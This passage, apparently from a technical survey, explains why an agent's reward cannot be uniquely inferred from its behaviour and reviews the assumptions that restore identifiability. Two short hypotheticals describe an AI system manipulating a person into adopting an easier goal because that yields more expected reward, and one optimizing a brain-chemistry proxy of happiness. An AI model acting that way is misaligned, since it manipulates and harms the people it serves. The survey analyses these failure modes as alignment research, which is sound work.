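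The indifferent planner, $p_\pi$, which the proof also uses, produces the same policy for every reward, so the reward can be set to zero. Armstrong and Mindermann call the greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent pairs degenerate, because anyone can construct them from the policy without learning anything about the agent.

### How much a helper can lose

A cautious helper might look for a course of action that is acceptable whichever explanation is true. The regret of a policy is the return it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward:

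$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}.$$

If every reward is possible, then for any policy $\pi$ the helper might follow,

$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi,R) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\pi',R} \text{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

In other words, the most that a careful helper can lose is at least half of what the most harmful helper could lose.

Suppose $R$ is the reward with the largest gap between the best policy's return, $M$, and the worst policy's return, $m$. If the helper's policy has a return of $G$ under $R$, its regret is $M - G$. Under the opposite reward $-R$, the best possible return is $-m$ and the helper gets $-G$, so its regret is $G - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward, so at least one of them is at least half of that maximum.

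In Home and Shop, suppose that only the original rewards and their opposites are possible. Walking and buying has a regret of 0 under the original rewards and 2 under their opposites. Stopping has a regret of 1 under both, and no policy has a smaller worst-case regret. If each reward could be anywhere between −4 and 4, the largest difference in return between two policies would be 10, for example when walking and buying returns 6 and stopping returns −4. Every policy would then have a worst-case regret of at least 5.

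Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proved it for a different problem. In that problem, a robot observes rewards through a sensor that may be wrong in some states. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot could conclude that showers are good, or that the reading is false and it should bake cakes instead. But the readings for cakes could also be false. If the true rewards were reversed and the sensor's errors reversed to match, the robot would see the same readings, so it would behave the same way in both cases and do badly in at least one.

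An agent's planner is like the faulty sensor because it makes behavior a distorted signal of the reward. Without any limit on the distortion, the signal contains no information. Everitt and colleagues say their result is "not surprising" for this reason, and then assume that the sensor works in some known states, such as the robot's laboratory. One anonymous reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, which NIPS published in 2018, thought that the regret bound added little to the earlier result and advised them to emphasize the simplicity argument.

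*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar theorem for the share of attainable value that a policy loses. Its simplest example has two states, and the true reward is 1 for being in one of them, but nobody knows which. The safest policy alternates between the states and loses half of the attainable value whichever state is rewarded.

### Why further observation does not help

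Amin and Singh showed that watching a rational agent in more environments can reduce the ambiguity of its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that when the agent may be irrational, watching it in any number of environments doesn't solve the problem.

Suppose the observer closes the Shop and tells the agent. The original agent now stops. The anti-rational agent also stops, because stopping is worth −1 to it and walking into the dead end is worth 0. For the greedy and indifferent explanations, being at Home with the Shop closed is another state. The policy is to stop in that state, so the greedy agent gets 1 for stopping there, and the indifferent planner produces stopping.

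Those two explanations can predict what the agent will do without first observing it. An indifferent planner has to contain the policy in some form, and the most compact form may be a program that calculates the best response to the original rewards. Such a planner predicts new behavior as well as the rational explanation does, even though it is paired with a reward of zero.

Knowing the agent's entire program may not be enough either. Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent that can press button 0 or button 1, while an outsider can press a third button, X. The agent presses button 0 every turn until somebody presses X. It then presses button 1 until somebody presses X again, and so on, and after a large number of turns it shuts off. That is the whole program. Three rewards seem natural:

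- The agent wants to press button 0, and X overrides its will, like forced brain surgery.
- The agent wants to press button 1, and X frees it from a constraint, such as an annoying social obligation.
- The agent always does what it wants, and X changes which button it enjoys.

If an outsider presses X for the first time with 100 turns left, the agent loses 100 presses of its favorite button according to the first explanation and gains 100 according to the second. According to the third, pressing X makes no difference. The program gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the others.

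A commenter on the post objected that the example omits the facts that would decide the question. For instance, if pressing X reduced the agent's evolutionary fitness, that would be a reason to regard it as damage. This argument adds the assumption that an agent's goals follow its fitness, and Armstrong and Mindermann deny this of people, whose goals are not those of evolution.

The choice of explanation matters whenever a system can influence the person it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising that manipulates people into buying a product, after which the advertiser concludes that they like it. They show that a system may even expect to gain from this mistake. Suppose a person's real goal is hard to achieve, and the system can provide an average reward of only 0.1 per step. It could instead persuade the person to pursue something easy, which would provide 1 per step if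 the new goal were genuine and 0.095 if the old one were still the real goal. If the system assigns a 1% probability to the new goal being genuine, its expected reward from persuading the person is $0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.095 \approx 0.104$ per step, slightly more than the 0.1 from helping with the original goal.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

Theorems of this type are called "no free lunch" theorems because they show that no method works without assumptions. Scientists also have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and their preference for simple ones, Occam's razor, is usually enough to get around such theorems. When simple patterns are more common than complicated ones, a method that looks for simple ones will do better than chance.

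Kolmogorov complexity is the most general measure of simplicity. The complexity $K_L(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program in the computer language $L$ that produces it. A simplicity prior gives each explanation a probability proportional to $2^{-K_L}$, so each additional bit halves the probability.

The greedy and indifferent explanations look complicated, because they contain a complete description of the agent's behavior. But every compatible pair contains one, since anyone can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann turn this observation into a proof with six basic operations:

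1. Attach a reward of zero to a planner.
2. Attach the greedy planner to a reward.
3. Apply a planner to its reward, which gives a policy.
4. Reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward.
5. Turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always produces it.
6. Turn a policy into the reward for following it.

Starting from any compatible pair, operations 3, 5 and 1 give the indifferent pair, and operations 3, 6 and 2 give the greedy one. Operation 4 then turns the greedy pair into the anti-greedy one. All six operations are easy to program. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop that compares the rewards for the available actions and keeps the largest.

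A language is "$c$-reasonable" if converting a pair into any of the degenerate pairs, or reversing its signs, never adds more than $c$ bits to its complexity. Now let $(p,R)$ be the simplest pair compatible with the policy. A program for the indifferent pair can first produce $(p,R)$ and then carry out the three operations, so

$$K_L(p_\pi, 0) \le K_L(p,R) + c.$$

The same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, so all three degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the simplest explanation (Proposition 7 of the paper). For example, if the simplest explanation takes a million bits and $c$ is 100, none of the three takes more than 1,000,100 bits.

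Proposition 8 compares a planner and reward $(p,R)$ with their negations $(-p,-R)$. Reversing both signs adds at most $c$ bits of complexity, and reversing them again restores the original pair. The complexities of the two pairs therefore differ by at most $c$, so the true pair, whatever it is, is about as simple as its opposite.

A difference of 100 bits is small compared with a million, but under a simplicity prior it corresponds to odds of $2^{100}$ to 1. Proposition 7 is therefore compatible with a prior that strongly favors the true pair, as long as the true pair is the simplest and the degenerate pairs are more complex by most of the permitted 100 bits. A NIPS reviewer of an earlier draft raised the related concern that the number of pairs as simple as the degenerate ones could grow exponentially with the constant $c$, and asked for an upper limit on $c$. The published paper gives no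 number, only the condition that $c$ be "intuitively low enough".

The odds between $R$ and the reversed reward $-R$ depend little on the agent. Suppose the extra minus signs take five bits. The prior then favors $R$ over $-R$ by 32 to 1, and no behavior can change those odds, because both pairs predict the same behavior. But in a language whose standard search routine finds the smallest number instead of the largest, the anti-rational planner might be shorter, and the same prior would favor $-R$.

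### Choosing a different language or measure

A simplicity prior would favor the true planner and reward if the programming language made that pair simple, but someone would have to know the pair already to design such a language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such languages exist. In one of them, the program "0" could produce the true pair, while every other pair took an enormous number of bits. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language that would exclude it.

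In other uses of Occam's razor, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. An object's complexity differs between two languages by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. With enough data, the evidence against a wrong theory outweighs this constant. But compatible planner-reward pairs all produce the same policy, so no amount of data on behavior can rule any of them out, and the choice of language continues to matter.

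Another idea is to count running time as well as length, since a short program can take absurdly long to run. The greedy pair looks wasteful by this standard. To choose an action, the greedy planner has to look up the reward for every available action, and each lookup runs the whole policy again to check whether the action matches. With ten actions, it takes about ten times as long as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures,

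$$\ell(p) + \ell(R) + \log t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell(p) + \ell(R) + t,$$

where $\ell$ is the length of a program and $t$ is the time needed to apply the planner to the reward.

Neither measure excludes the indifferent pair, because its planner ignores the reward and runs the policy once. The greedy pair can also avoid the extra time if its planner can read the program that computes the reward. The planner checks whether this program has the form "1 if the action matches the policy, otherwise 0". If so, it runs the policy once and takes the resulting action. The paper only sketches the proof of this extension. Like Proposition 7, the extension shows that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum but not that the true pair is far from it.

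Restricting the complexity of only one component doesn't work either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has one of the simplest possible planners. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude both pairs, but not a mixture of them. In Home and Shop, for example, the planner could always walk from Home, whatever the reward, and act greedily at the Shop, with a reward of 1 for buying and 0 for everything else. This pair divides the description of the behavior between the planner and the reward, but it's no closer to the agent's true planner and reward.

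The proofs don't cover the many other complexity penalties that machine learning researchers use. An editor's note on Armstrong's post says that the argument is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and "does not clearly generalize", but that it is still a sign that other penalties would fail too.

### Is the true explanation more complex than it needs to be?

To show that Occam's razor leads to the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the planner-reward pair that people would consider reasonable to be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits the policy. They state this as an informal conjecture (Conjecture 9). A formal version would need a definition of "reasonable", and anyone with such a definition could use it to find the right pair directly.

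Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security number, and those digits influenced how much they said they would pay for various goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner has to include the size of this effect on that person for every product, along with hundreds of other biases. People find it easy to judge each other's mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann compare this ability to social skills, which also feel simple and are very hard to program.

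The second argument is that a reasonable pair contains information that isn't in the policy. In the earlier example, the agent stops at Home but would buy at the Shop. Stopping is a mistake that lowers its reward by 1 if the agent is short-sighted and has the original rewards, but it isn't a mistake if the agent is a perfect planner. The policy is the same in both cases, so we have to add the information about which choices are mistakes. This information is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the greedy and indifferent agents never make mistakes by their own standards and the anti-greedy agent makes the same mistake at every step.

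For people, the additional information may depend on who supplies it. In a 1984 study by Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a standard test of decision theory that uses choices between gambles. The subjects disagreed about what a rational person would do, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of survey questions can also change what people say about their values. So a person's own account of their biases is one of several possible accounts.

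Philosophers and economists have long looked for a general method of inferring goals from behavior but haven't found one. Economists' theory of revealed preference comes closest, but it assumes that people are rational, so it would imply that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't want to reach it.

The draft reviewed for NIPS included a formal assumption that a person's biases are complex even for someone who already knows the policy. One reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified, but found it convincing after reading the authors' reply. The published paper instead supports the claim with the informal conjecture and these arguments.

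### Whether the shortest route to behavior goes through goals

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that none of this shows that Occam's razor fails. The degenerate pairs need a program that produces the policy, and the shortest such program might work by first producing the person's real planner and reward and then applying the planner to the reward. If so, the degenerate pairs contain the real pair and are slightly longer than it, so a search through explanations in order of length would find the real pair first.

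This possibility is consistent with both propositions, and it weakens each argument for the conjecture. Human biases may be very complicated, but human behavior is too, so the question is whether a program that leaves out goals and biases could produce that behavior in fewer bits.

Additional information doesn't make a pair more complex either. For example, the shortest program that prints the first million prime numbers probably contains a definition of a prime, which appears nowhere in the list. The list's complexity is defined as the length of this program, which is still much shorter than the list. Similarly, the shortest program for a person's behavior could contain information about which choices are mistakes without any added complexity.

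Kokotajlo also objected that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and they could construct degenerate explanations too. One has empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that happens. Another treats the whole history of the universe as the initial condition and has laws that do nothing. Physicists are still searching for the true laws, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is a poor guide to them.

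*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that people use theories of physics and explanations of a person for different purposes. If general relativity and a variant of it make the same predictions forever, it doesn't matter which one a physicist uses. But when two explanations of a person make the same predictions forever, a helper who relies on the wrong one may do the opposite of what the person wants.

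This reply is right about prediction, but physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions. Someone who believed that the law is a list of all events would conclude that different initial conditions would have changed nothing. Physicists therefore need the right division between laws and conditions for some purposes, as a helper needs the right division between planner and reward. Physicists can often set up new conditions and see what happens, but an observer can't give a person a different reward while keeping the planner fixed, at least not without already knowing which is which.

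Everyday judgments offer some support for Kokotajlo's side. Suppose somebody gives a little money to charity in public and never checks whether the charity is any good. This person might care about the poor but have several biases that happen to produce this pattern, or might just want to look generous. The second explanation is simpler, and many people would believe it for that reason.

The dispute depends on how people produce their behavior. If the brain has one part that represents what the person wants and another that works out how to get it, the shortest description of the behavior may well have the same two parts. But if behavior comes from a mixture of habits, impulses and partial plans, the shortest description might not divide naturally into a planner and a reward. Many ways of dividing it would then give descriptions of nearly the same length, for instance by putting a little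 more impatience in the planner and a little less desire in the reward. There would be no particular reason for the shortest of these to match what the person would endorse. Partly for this reason, Kokotajlo suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient, and objected only to the arguments for that conclusion.

Kokotajlo's hypothesis, even if true, doesn't remove the near tie between a reward and its opposite. A programmer who writes a chess program can score positions by how good they are and choose the highest score, or by how bad they are and choose the lowest. The two programs play the same moves and are almost the same length. Most people would say that both programs are trying to win, because they are good at winning. That judgment assumes that an agent's goal is something it achieves, and this assumption is separate from simplicity.

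### Requiring a simple goal and a capable agent

Comments on Armstrong's post suggested explicitly assuming that the reward is simple and that the agent is much better at achieving it than someone who acts at random. This excludes all of the strange explanations of a person. People are terrible at achieving the opposite of what they want, nobody can be better than random at achieving a reward that is always zero, and the reward for doing exactly what one does is as complicated as the behavior itself. One commenter pointed out that even a single observation is informative, because someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, probably doesn't want to be stabbed.

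Armstrong agreed that a few such rules would exclude the examples in the post, but not that they would lead to the right reward. Many other wrong rewards are still simpler than the true one, and excluding them would take more and more rules, until the rules amounted to a description of the true reward. Another reply was that any such rule will be wrong somewhere. If people's actions are making a disaster more likely than random behavior would, a system that assumes they are good at achieving their goals could conclude that they want the disaster.

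Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has developed the idea into a formula. As *PreDCA* describes it, the probability that an agent has utility function $U$ is

$$P(U) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{P_{\pi' \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\pi') \ge U(\pi)\,\big]},$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi'$ is a random policy drawn from a distribution $\xi$. The numerator favors simple utility functions. The denominator is the chance that a random policy does at least as well as the agent, so dividing by it favors goals that the agent is unusually good at achieving.

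Suppose the four policies in Home and Shop are equally likely. Under the original rewards, only the agent's own policy does as well as the agent, so the denominator is 1/4. Under the reversed rewards, every policy does at least as well, so the denominator is 1. It is also 1 if all rewards are zero. Dividing by the denominator therefore multiplies the odds of the original rewards against either alternative by four. But the denominator is also 1/4 under the reward for doing whatever the agent does, so only the numerator can exclude that reward.

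If all policies are equally likely, the numerator's penalty on complexity isn't enough to rule out a goal of copying the person's behavior. Suppose a person makes a million choices between two options, and a program of 100,000 bits reproduces all of them. A utility function that rewards copying this program has a complexity of about 100,000, and the chance that a random policy does as well is $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, so the utility function's score is about $2^{900{,}000}$. Suppose also that the person's real goal takes only 1,000 bits to describe, and one random policy in $2^{500{,}000}$ would achieve it as well as the person does. The real goal's score is then $2^{499{,}000}$, far lower than the copying goal's.

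The remedy is to make simple policies more likely in the random draw too. The chance of drawing the person's exact policy is then about $2^{-100{,}000}$, which cancels the complexity of the copying goal and leaves it with a score of about 1. If every policy that achieves the real goal equally well takes at least 60,000 bits, the real goal scores higher, at roughly $2^{59{,}000}$. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes Kosoy's measure as the gap between the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the agent and the complexity of the utility function. For the real goal, that gap is 59,000 bits.

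*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar restriction. It adapts the entropy planner to measure how strongly a policy pursues some utility function. If the candidate utility functions could assign a reward to every individual action, any policy would count as pursuing a goal, so the measure has to exclude such rewards or penalize their complexity.

Kosoy's formula works poorly for ideal agents. A program that searches all possible actions for those that best achieve a goal is only slightly longer than a description of the goal. If such a program takes 1,300 bits and the goal takes 1,000, the gap shrinks from 59,000 bits to 300, even though the agent pursues the goal perfectly. A workable version of the formula also has to count computing time, because an exhaustive search would take far too long.

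The formula also does not always give a single answer. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 overview of Kosoy's research, included a conjecture about when an agent's utility function is essentially unique. A reader asked what would happen if the utility function changed only in situations the agent never reaches. The reply conceded that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false" and suggested repairs. In Home and Shop, for example, walking and buying is still better than the other three policies if stopping has a reward of 0 instead of 1.

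Preferring simple goals creates a further problem when the agent is a person. One comment on *PreDCA* compares two utility functions. The first counts certain chemical states in the brain as happiness, and the second describes happiness as people would understand it if they were much wiser. The first is probably much simpler, and ordinary human behavior may promote both about equally well, since the things people do to live well also tend to produce those chemical states. The formula would then select the first, and a system that optimized it might put everyone's brain in a vat and keep it permanently happy.

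## Assumptions about rewards and environments that restore a unique reward

An observer who knows the agent's planner can often recover a unique reward with more data or assumptions, such as behavior from a second environment, a restriction on the form of the reward, or a reward the observer already knows. These don't help if the planner could be anything, since a planner that ignores its reward can produce the agent's behavior in any number of environments.

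In Home and Shop, the behavior of a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta = 1$ does not determine the value $h$ of Home or the value $v$ of the Shop. The rewards are $h - 0.5v$ for walking, $h - 1$ for stopping, $v$ for buying and $v - 4$ for leaving.

### Watching the agent with the Shop closed

Suppose the observer also watches the agent after the Shop closes and the road becomes a dead end. The agent knows about the closure and now walks with probability 0.269. The log-odds of walking in the two environments are

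$$\text{open: } R_{\text{walk}} + 0.5v - R_{\text{stop}} = 1, \qquad \text{closed: } R_{\text{walk}} - R_{\text{stop}} = -1.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $0.5v = 2$, so $v = 4$. The reward is 4 for buying and 0 for leaving. The immediate reward is 1 higher for stopping than for walking, but $h$ is still unknown. No action leads to Home, so none of the agent's choices depend on how good it is to be there.

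The observer can learn $h$ from a third environment. Suppose leaving the Shop takes the agent back to Home instead of ending the run. Leaving is then worth $0.5h$, and the original agent buys 95.3% of the time instead of 98.2%. The log-odds of buying fall from 4 to 3, so $0.5h = 1$. This gives $h = 2$, and the observer now knows all four rewards.

Changing the discount factor can also identify $v$, without closing the Shop. With a discount factor of 0.1 and the Shop open, the agent walks 35% of the time, or log-odds of −0.6. Comparing this with the original log-odds gives $0.4v = 1.6$, so $v$ is again 4.

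The method relies on the agent knowing what has changed. An agent that hasn't heard about the closure will still walk 73% of the time. An observer who thinks the agent has heard will conclude that $0.5v = 0$ and that it places no value on reaching the Shop.

The reward for walking must also be the same whether or not the agent arrives. If rewards can depend on the next state, potential shaping leaves behavior unchanged under all dynamics, so observing more environments with the same discount factor can't rule it out. For example, the earlier shaped rewards, with a potential of 3 at the Shop, fit the behavior in all three environments above if the agent gets the 1.5 for walking only when it arrives.

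### When two environments are different enough

Amin and Singh study an observer who can choose the environments in which the agent acts. They separate ambiguity that remains in every environment, such as a change of units, from ambiguity that further experiments can remove. If the observer can set the dynamics freely, the number of environments needed to eliminate the removable ambiguity grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the error the observer will accept.

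If an agent plans perfectly, each choice shows only which option is better, but a series of well-chosen environments can quickly narrow down its possible rewards. In Home and Shop, the observer could vary the probability that the road is open. The original agent walks if this probability is above one half and stops if it is below. By testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time, the observer can find this threshold to within 0.001 in ten environments. The threshold shows that the reward for stopping exceeds the reward for walking by a quarter of the Shop's value, although the scale of the rewards remains unknown.

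Few observers can set the dynamics freely. When the choice of environments is limited, Amin and Singh propose picking the one that will rule out the most remaining rewards. In a simple maze, this did much better than IRL from a single environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses many tasks, to learn a reward that works for new ones. It points out that having a person and a machine act together, as in cooperative IRL, does not remove the ambiguity if they share only one environment.

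With an agent that randomizes, two environments can be enough, because its choice probabilities show how large the differences are. Cao and colleagues prove this for the entropy planner. With a weight of 1 on the entropy bonus, the policy and the state values together determine the reward:

$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

An agent with the same reward in two environments has two policies, which the observer sees, and two value functions, which are unknown. The right-hand side must give the same reward in both environments. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this provides $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknown values. The equations determine the reward up to a constant if

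$$w_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)\,w_1(s') = w_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)\,w_2(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

holds only when $w_1$ and $w_2$ are constant. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments "value-distinguishing". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets the condition in terms of shaping. A potential in one environment and a potential in the other must never change the reward in the same way, unless both potentials are constant. Home and Shop violates this condition when the only change is the closure of the Shop, because a potential at Home alone adds the same amount to the rewards for walking and stopping whether the Shop is open or closed.

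The condition is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced it to computing the rank of a matrix. The matrix contains the coefficients of the equations, with one row for each state-action pair and $2n$ columns. The two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is $2n - 1$. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. Two versions of a grid world with 100 squares, one where 40% of moves went to a random neighboring square and one where 20% did, also passed the test.

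Two environments can pass this test and still be too similar to be useful. Suppose that instead of closing the Shop, we keep the road open 99% of the time. The log-odds of walking then change by only 0.02. With a million visits to Home in each environment, the estimate of $v$ has a standard error of about 0.6, compared with 0.006 when the Shop closes. Errors in the estimated dynamics also matter, because a tiny error can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore require that, if the estimated transition matrices are off by at most $\epsilon$, the second-smallest singular value of the combined matrix be larger than $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}$ times the larger discount factor.

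Rolland and colleagues assume that all the agents they compare have the same reward. That assumption is doubtful for two different people, so it may be safer to observe one agent as its environment changes, as they suggest for economics and finance.

### Preferences that no change of environment reveals

Suppose an agent gets an extra reward of 3 on sunny days, whatever it does. It can't influence the weather, so this reward never affects its choices. An observer could close roads, move the Shop or watch the agent in a rainier country without learning that it likes sunshine.

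Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, no number of environments determines the reward up to a constant. Many economic models contain such variables, for example customer demand or stock prices.

The missing part of the reward may not matter for predicting behavior, though. Rolland and colleagues show that all rewards that fit two environments lead to optimal behavior in a third if and only if observing the agent in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. The observer can check this from the dynamics alone.

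One test of the condition used a grid where wind pushes the agent. Each of the grid's 400 states includes the wind's direction, which the agent cannot affect, so the reward is not identifiable. Observing agents under four wind patterns was still enough to train an optimal agent for other patterns, and observing more agents did not improve the result.

They also studied a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The matrix for two low-volatility environments had a rank of 552, far short of the required 799. Data from these environments were still enough to predict the firm's behavior at 15 times the higher of their two volatility values. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, existing capital and new investment, they recovered the weights exactly. This assumption also ruled out adding an arbitrary constant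 to the reward, because no weighted sum of these three quantities is constant.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Many IRL researchers assume that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. All actions in a state then bring the same immediate reward, so any difference between their Q-values comes from the states they lead to. When the agent chooses between two actions that lead to different states, we can infer the difference in value between those states from its choice probabilities.

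To recover the whole reward, the observer has to connect these comparisons. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both from the same state in one step by taking different actions. If a chain of links connects every pair of states, the observer can work out all differences in value, and then the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient when the outcomes of actions are certain. It also works for uncertain outcomes if the agent has enough different actions in each state. Fu, Luo and Levine gave a similar condition earlier but did not make the role of actions clear. If an agent has only one action in each state, the observer learns nothing about its reward, even if random outcomes lead from one state to many others.

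The observer can sometimes tell that this assumption is wrong. There are about $nk$ equations for $n$ unknown values, so many policies don't fit any state-only reward. In Home and Shop, buying and leaving both end the run, so an agent that cared only about states would do each half the time. The original agent buys 98% of the time, so its reward can't depend only on the state. But an observer who saw the agent only at Home would not notice this. They would assume that walking and stopping bring the same immediate reward and conclude that the Shop is worth 2 when it is worth 4.

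If an agent always alternates between two groups of states, no state in one group is linked to a state in the other. The observer can then add $c$ to every reward in one group and subtract $c/\gamma$ from every reward in the other. Since $c + \gamma(-c/\gamma) = 0$, the changes cancel over each pair of steps, whatever the agent does.

A deadline can make rewards identifiable even when they depend on actions. An agent with little time left acts differently from one with plenty, much as if it were in another environment. If the original agent is at Home with one step left, it has no time to buy anything, so it walks 27% of the time. With two steps left, it walks 73% of the time. The observer would get the same probabilities by closing the Shop.

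In 2021 Kim and colleagues used this idea to find when a reward that stays the same over time is identifiable from an agent with a fixed deadline. Their result was for actions with deterministic outcomes, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random ones. In the deterministic case of the extended result, a long enough deadline makes the reward identifiable if the agent can reach every state from its starting point and return to the start by loops whose lengths have no common factor greater than 1. For example, suppose the agent can go from A to B or C, from C to B, and from B to A. Its loops from A take two or three steps, and a deadline of seven steps is enough. If all loops had an even length, the agent would alternate between two groups of states again, and the same $c$ and $-c/\gamma$ would cancel.

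### Learning the reward and the potential separately

Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to learn a state-only reward without solving these equations directly. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from those of a learner, while the learner tries to make its steps look like the demonstrator's. The classifier scores each step by

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

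Here $g$ and $h$ are separate neural networks. $h$ is meant to learn the potential, so that $g$ is left with the agent's own reward.

Fu and colleagues tested whether this reward would still work after the agent's body changed. They inferred a reward from a running, simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, then disabled two of its legs and trained it again with the inferred reward. The ant needed a new way of moving, so copying the old behavior would not work. With a state-only reward, it learned to move again, although not as well as with the true reward. It failed when the inferred reward could also depend on actions.

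Kang explains why restricting $g$ to states matters. When training succeeds perfectly, the classifier can't distinguish the learner from the demonstrator, and the score equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probability, which an observer could calculate without adversarial training. If $g$ can also depend on the action, any $h$ can produce the right score, with $g$ making up the difference.

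Kang proves that the method does recover the agent's reward up to a constant if four conditions hold:

- The agent's reward and the network $g$ depend only on the state.
- Each action has a certain outcome.
- The agent can reach every state from some other state in one step, and all states are linked.
- Training reaches the exact solution.

If outcomes are random, the score depends on which state comes next, so it may not be able to match the choice probability. A 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues fixes this by averaging $h$ over the possible next states, but the reward can still be ambiguous. For example, if all the agent's actions lead to the same average potential, that potential can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

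### Rewards that rarely change

If the reward can change over time, the ambiguity is even greater, because the values of all the states are unknown at every time step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) reduce this ambiguity in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* by looking for the reward that changes least often. For example, someone who explores a new place, looks for water when thirsty and later goes home might have only three different rewards over the whole trip.

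Their algorithm works backwards from the end. It finds the longest final period that a single reward can explain, then does the same for the period before it, until it reaches the start. They prove that this gives the smallest number of changes, in reasonable computing time. But more than one reward may achieve this number, and the agent's real reward may change more often.

In a grid of 25 squares where the reward changed five times over 50 steps, the algorithm found all five changes when it had the exact policy. When the policy was estimated from recorded runs, the algorithm needed eight million runs to do as well. It found an average of 3.5 changes with a million runs and 1.1 with 200,000. With less data, more explanations fit within the margin of error, and the algorithm chooses one with fewer changes.

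Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that change continually but are always a mixture of a few unknown features, such as being at home or near water. They use a standard approximation to look for the smallest number of features that can explain the behavior. In two new grids, one with barriers and one where the agent often got stuck, their inferred reward predicted behavior almost as well as the true reward and better than two earlier methods. This supports the assumption for an agent whose reward had only two features, but a person's preferences may not reduce to a few features.

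### Knowing one reward in each state

Economists usually assume that they already know the reward for one action in each state, which they call the anchor action. This action is often doing nothing, with a reward of zero. It is the reference option in Magnac and Thesmar's theorem. Hotz and Miller had already recovered the differences between Q-values, and the anchor action sets the level of the Q-values.

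Kang gives a proof that also serves as a method for finding the reward. If $a_s$ is the anchor action in state $s$ and the agent uses the entropy planner, then

$$V(s) = R(s,a_s) - \log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

The less often the agent takes the anchor action, the better its other options must be, so the state's value is higher. The state values are the only unknowns in the equations, which have exactly one solution. The other rewards then follow from the Bellman equation.

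In Home and Shop, suppose the observer knows that leaving has a reward of 0 and stopping has a reward of 1. Under the entropy planner, the agent leaves the Shop with probability 0.018 and stops at Home with probability 0.267. The soft value is therefore $-\log 0.018 \approx 4.02$ at the Shop and $1 - \log 0.267 \approx 2.32$ at Home. The Bellman equation then gives the true rewards, 4 for buying and 0 for walking.

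If the observer instead assumes that stopping has a reward of 0, the inferred reward for walking is −1. Both rewards at Home are too low by 1, but this does no harm as long as no action leads there. A mistaken assumption about the Shop is more serious. The table shows what a Boltzmann-rational observer would infer from the same behavior under different assumptions about it, and how often they would expect the agent to walk after the road becomes a dead end.

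| Assumption | Buying | Leaving | Walking minus stopping | Predicted walking when closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaving has a reward of 0 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| the two Shop rewards average 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 50% |
| leaving has a reward of −3 | 1 | −3 | 0.5 | 62% |
| all states are equally good | 0 | −4 | 1 | 73% |

Every row fits the behavior perfectly while the Shop is open. For the original agent, only the first row gives the right prediction for the closed Shop. But if the agent hates leaving empty-handed, the usual assumption that leaving has a reward of 0 gives 27% instead of the correct 62%. More data from the open Shop would make the observer more certain of the wrong answer.

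Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly assume that all states are equally valuable, as in the last row. This amounts to assuming that the agent looks only one step ahead.

Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which behavior the model can represent. That is true in the original environment, but using the inferred reward to predict the effect of closing the Shop relies on a factual claim about how much the agent minds leaving without a purchase.

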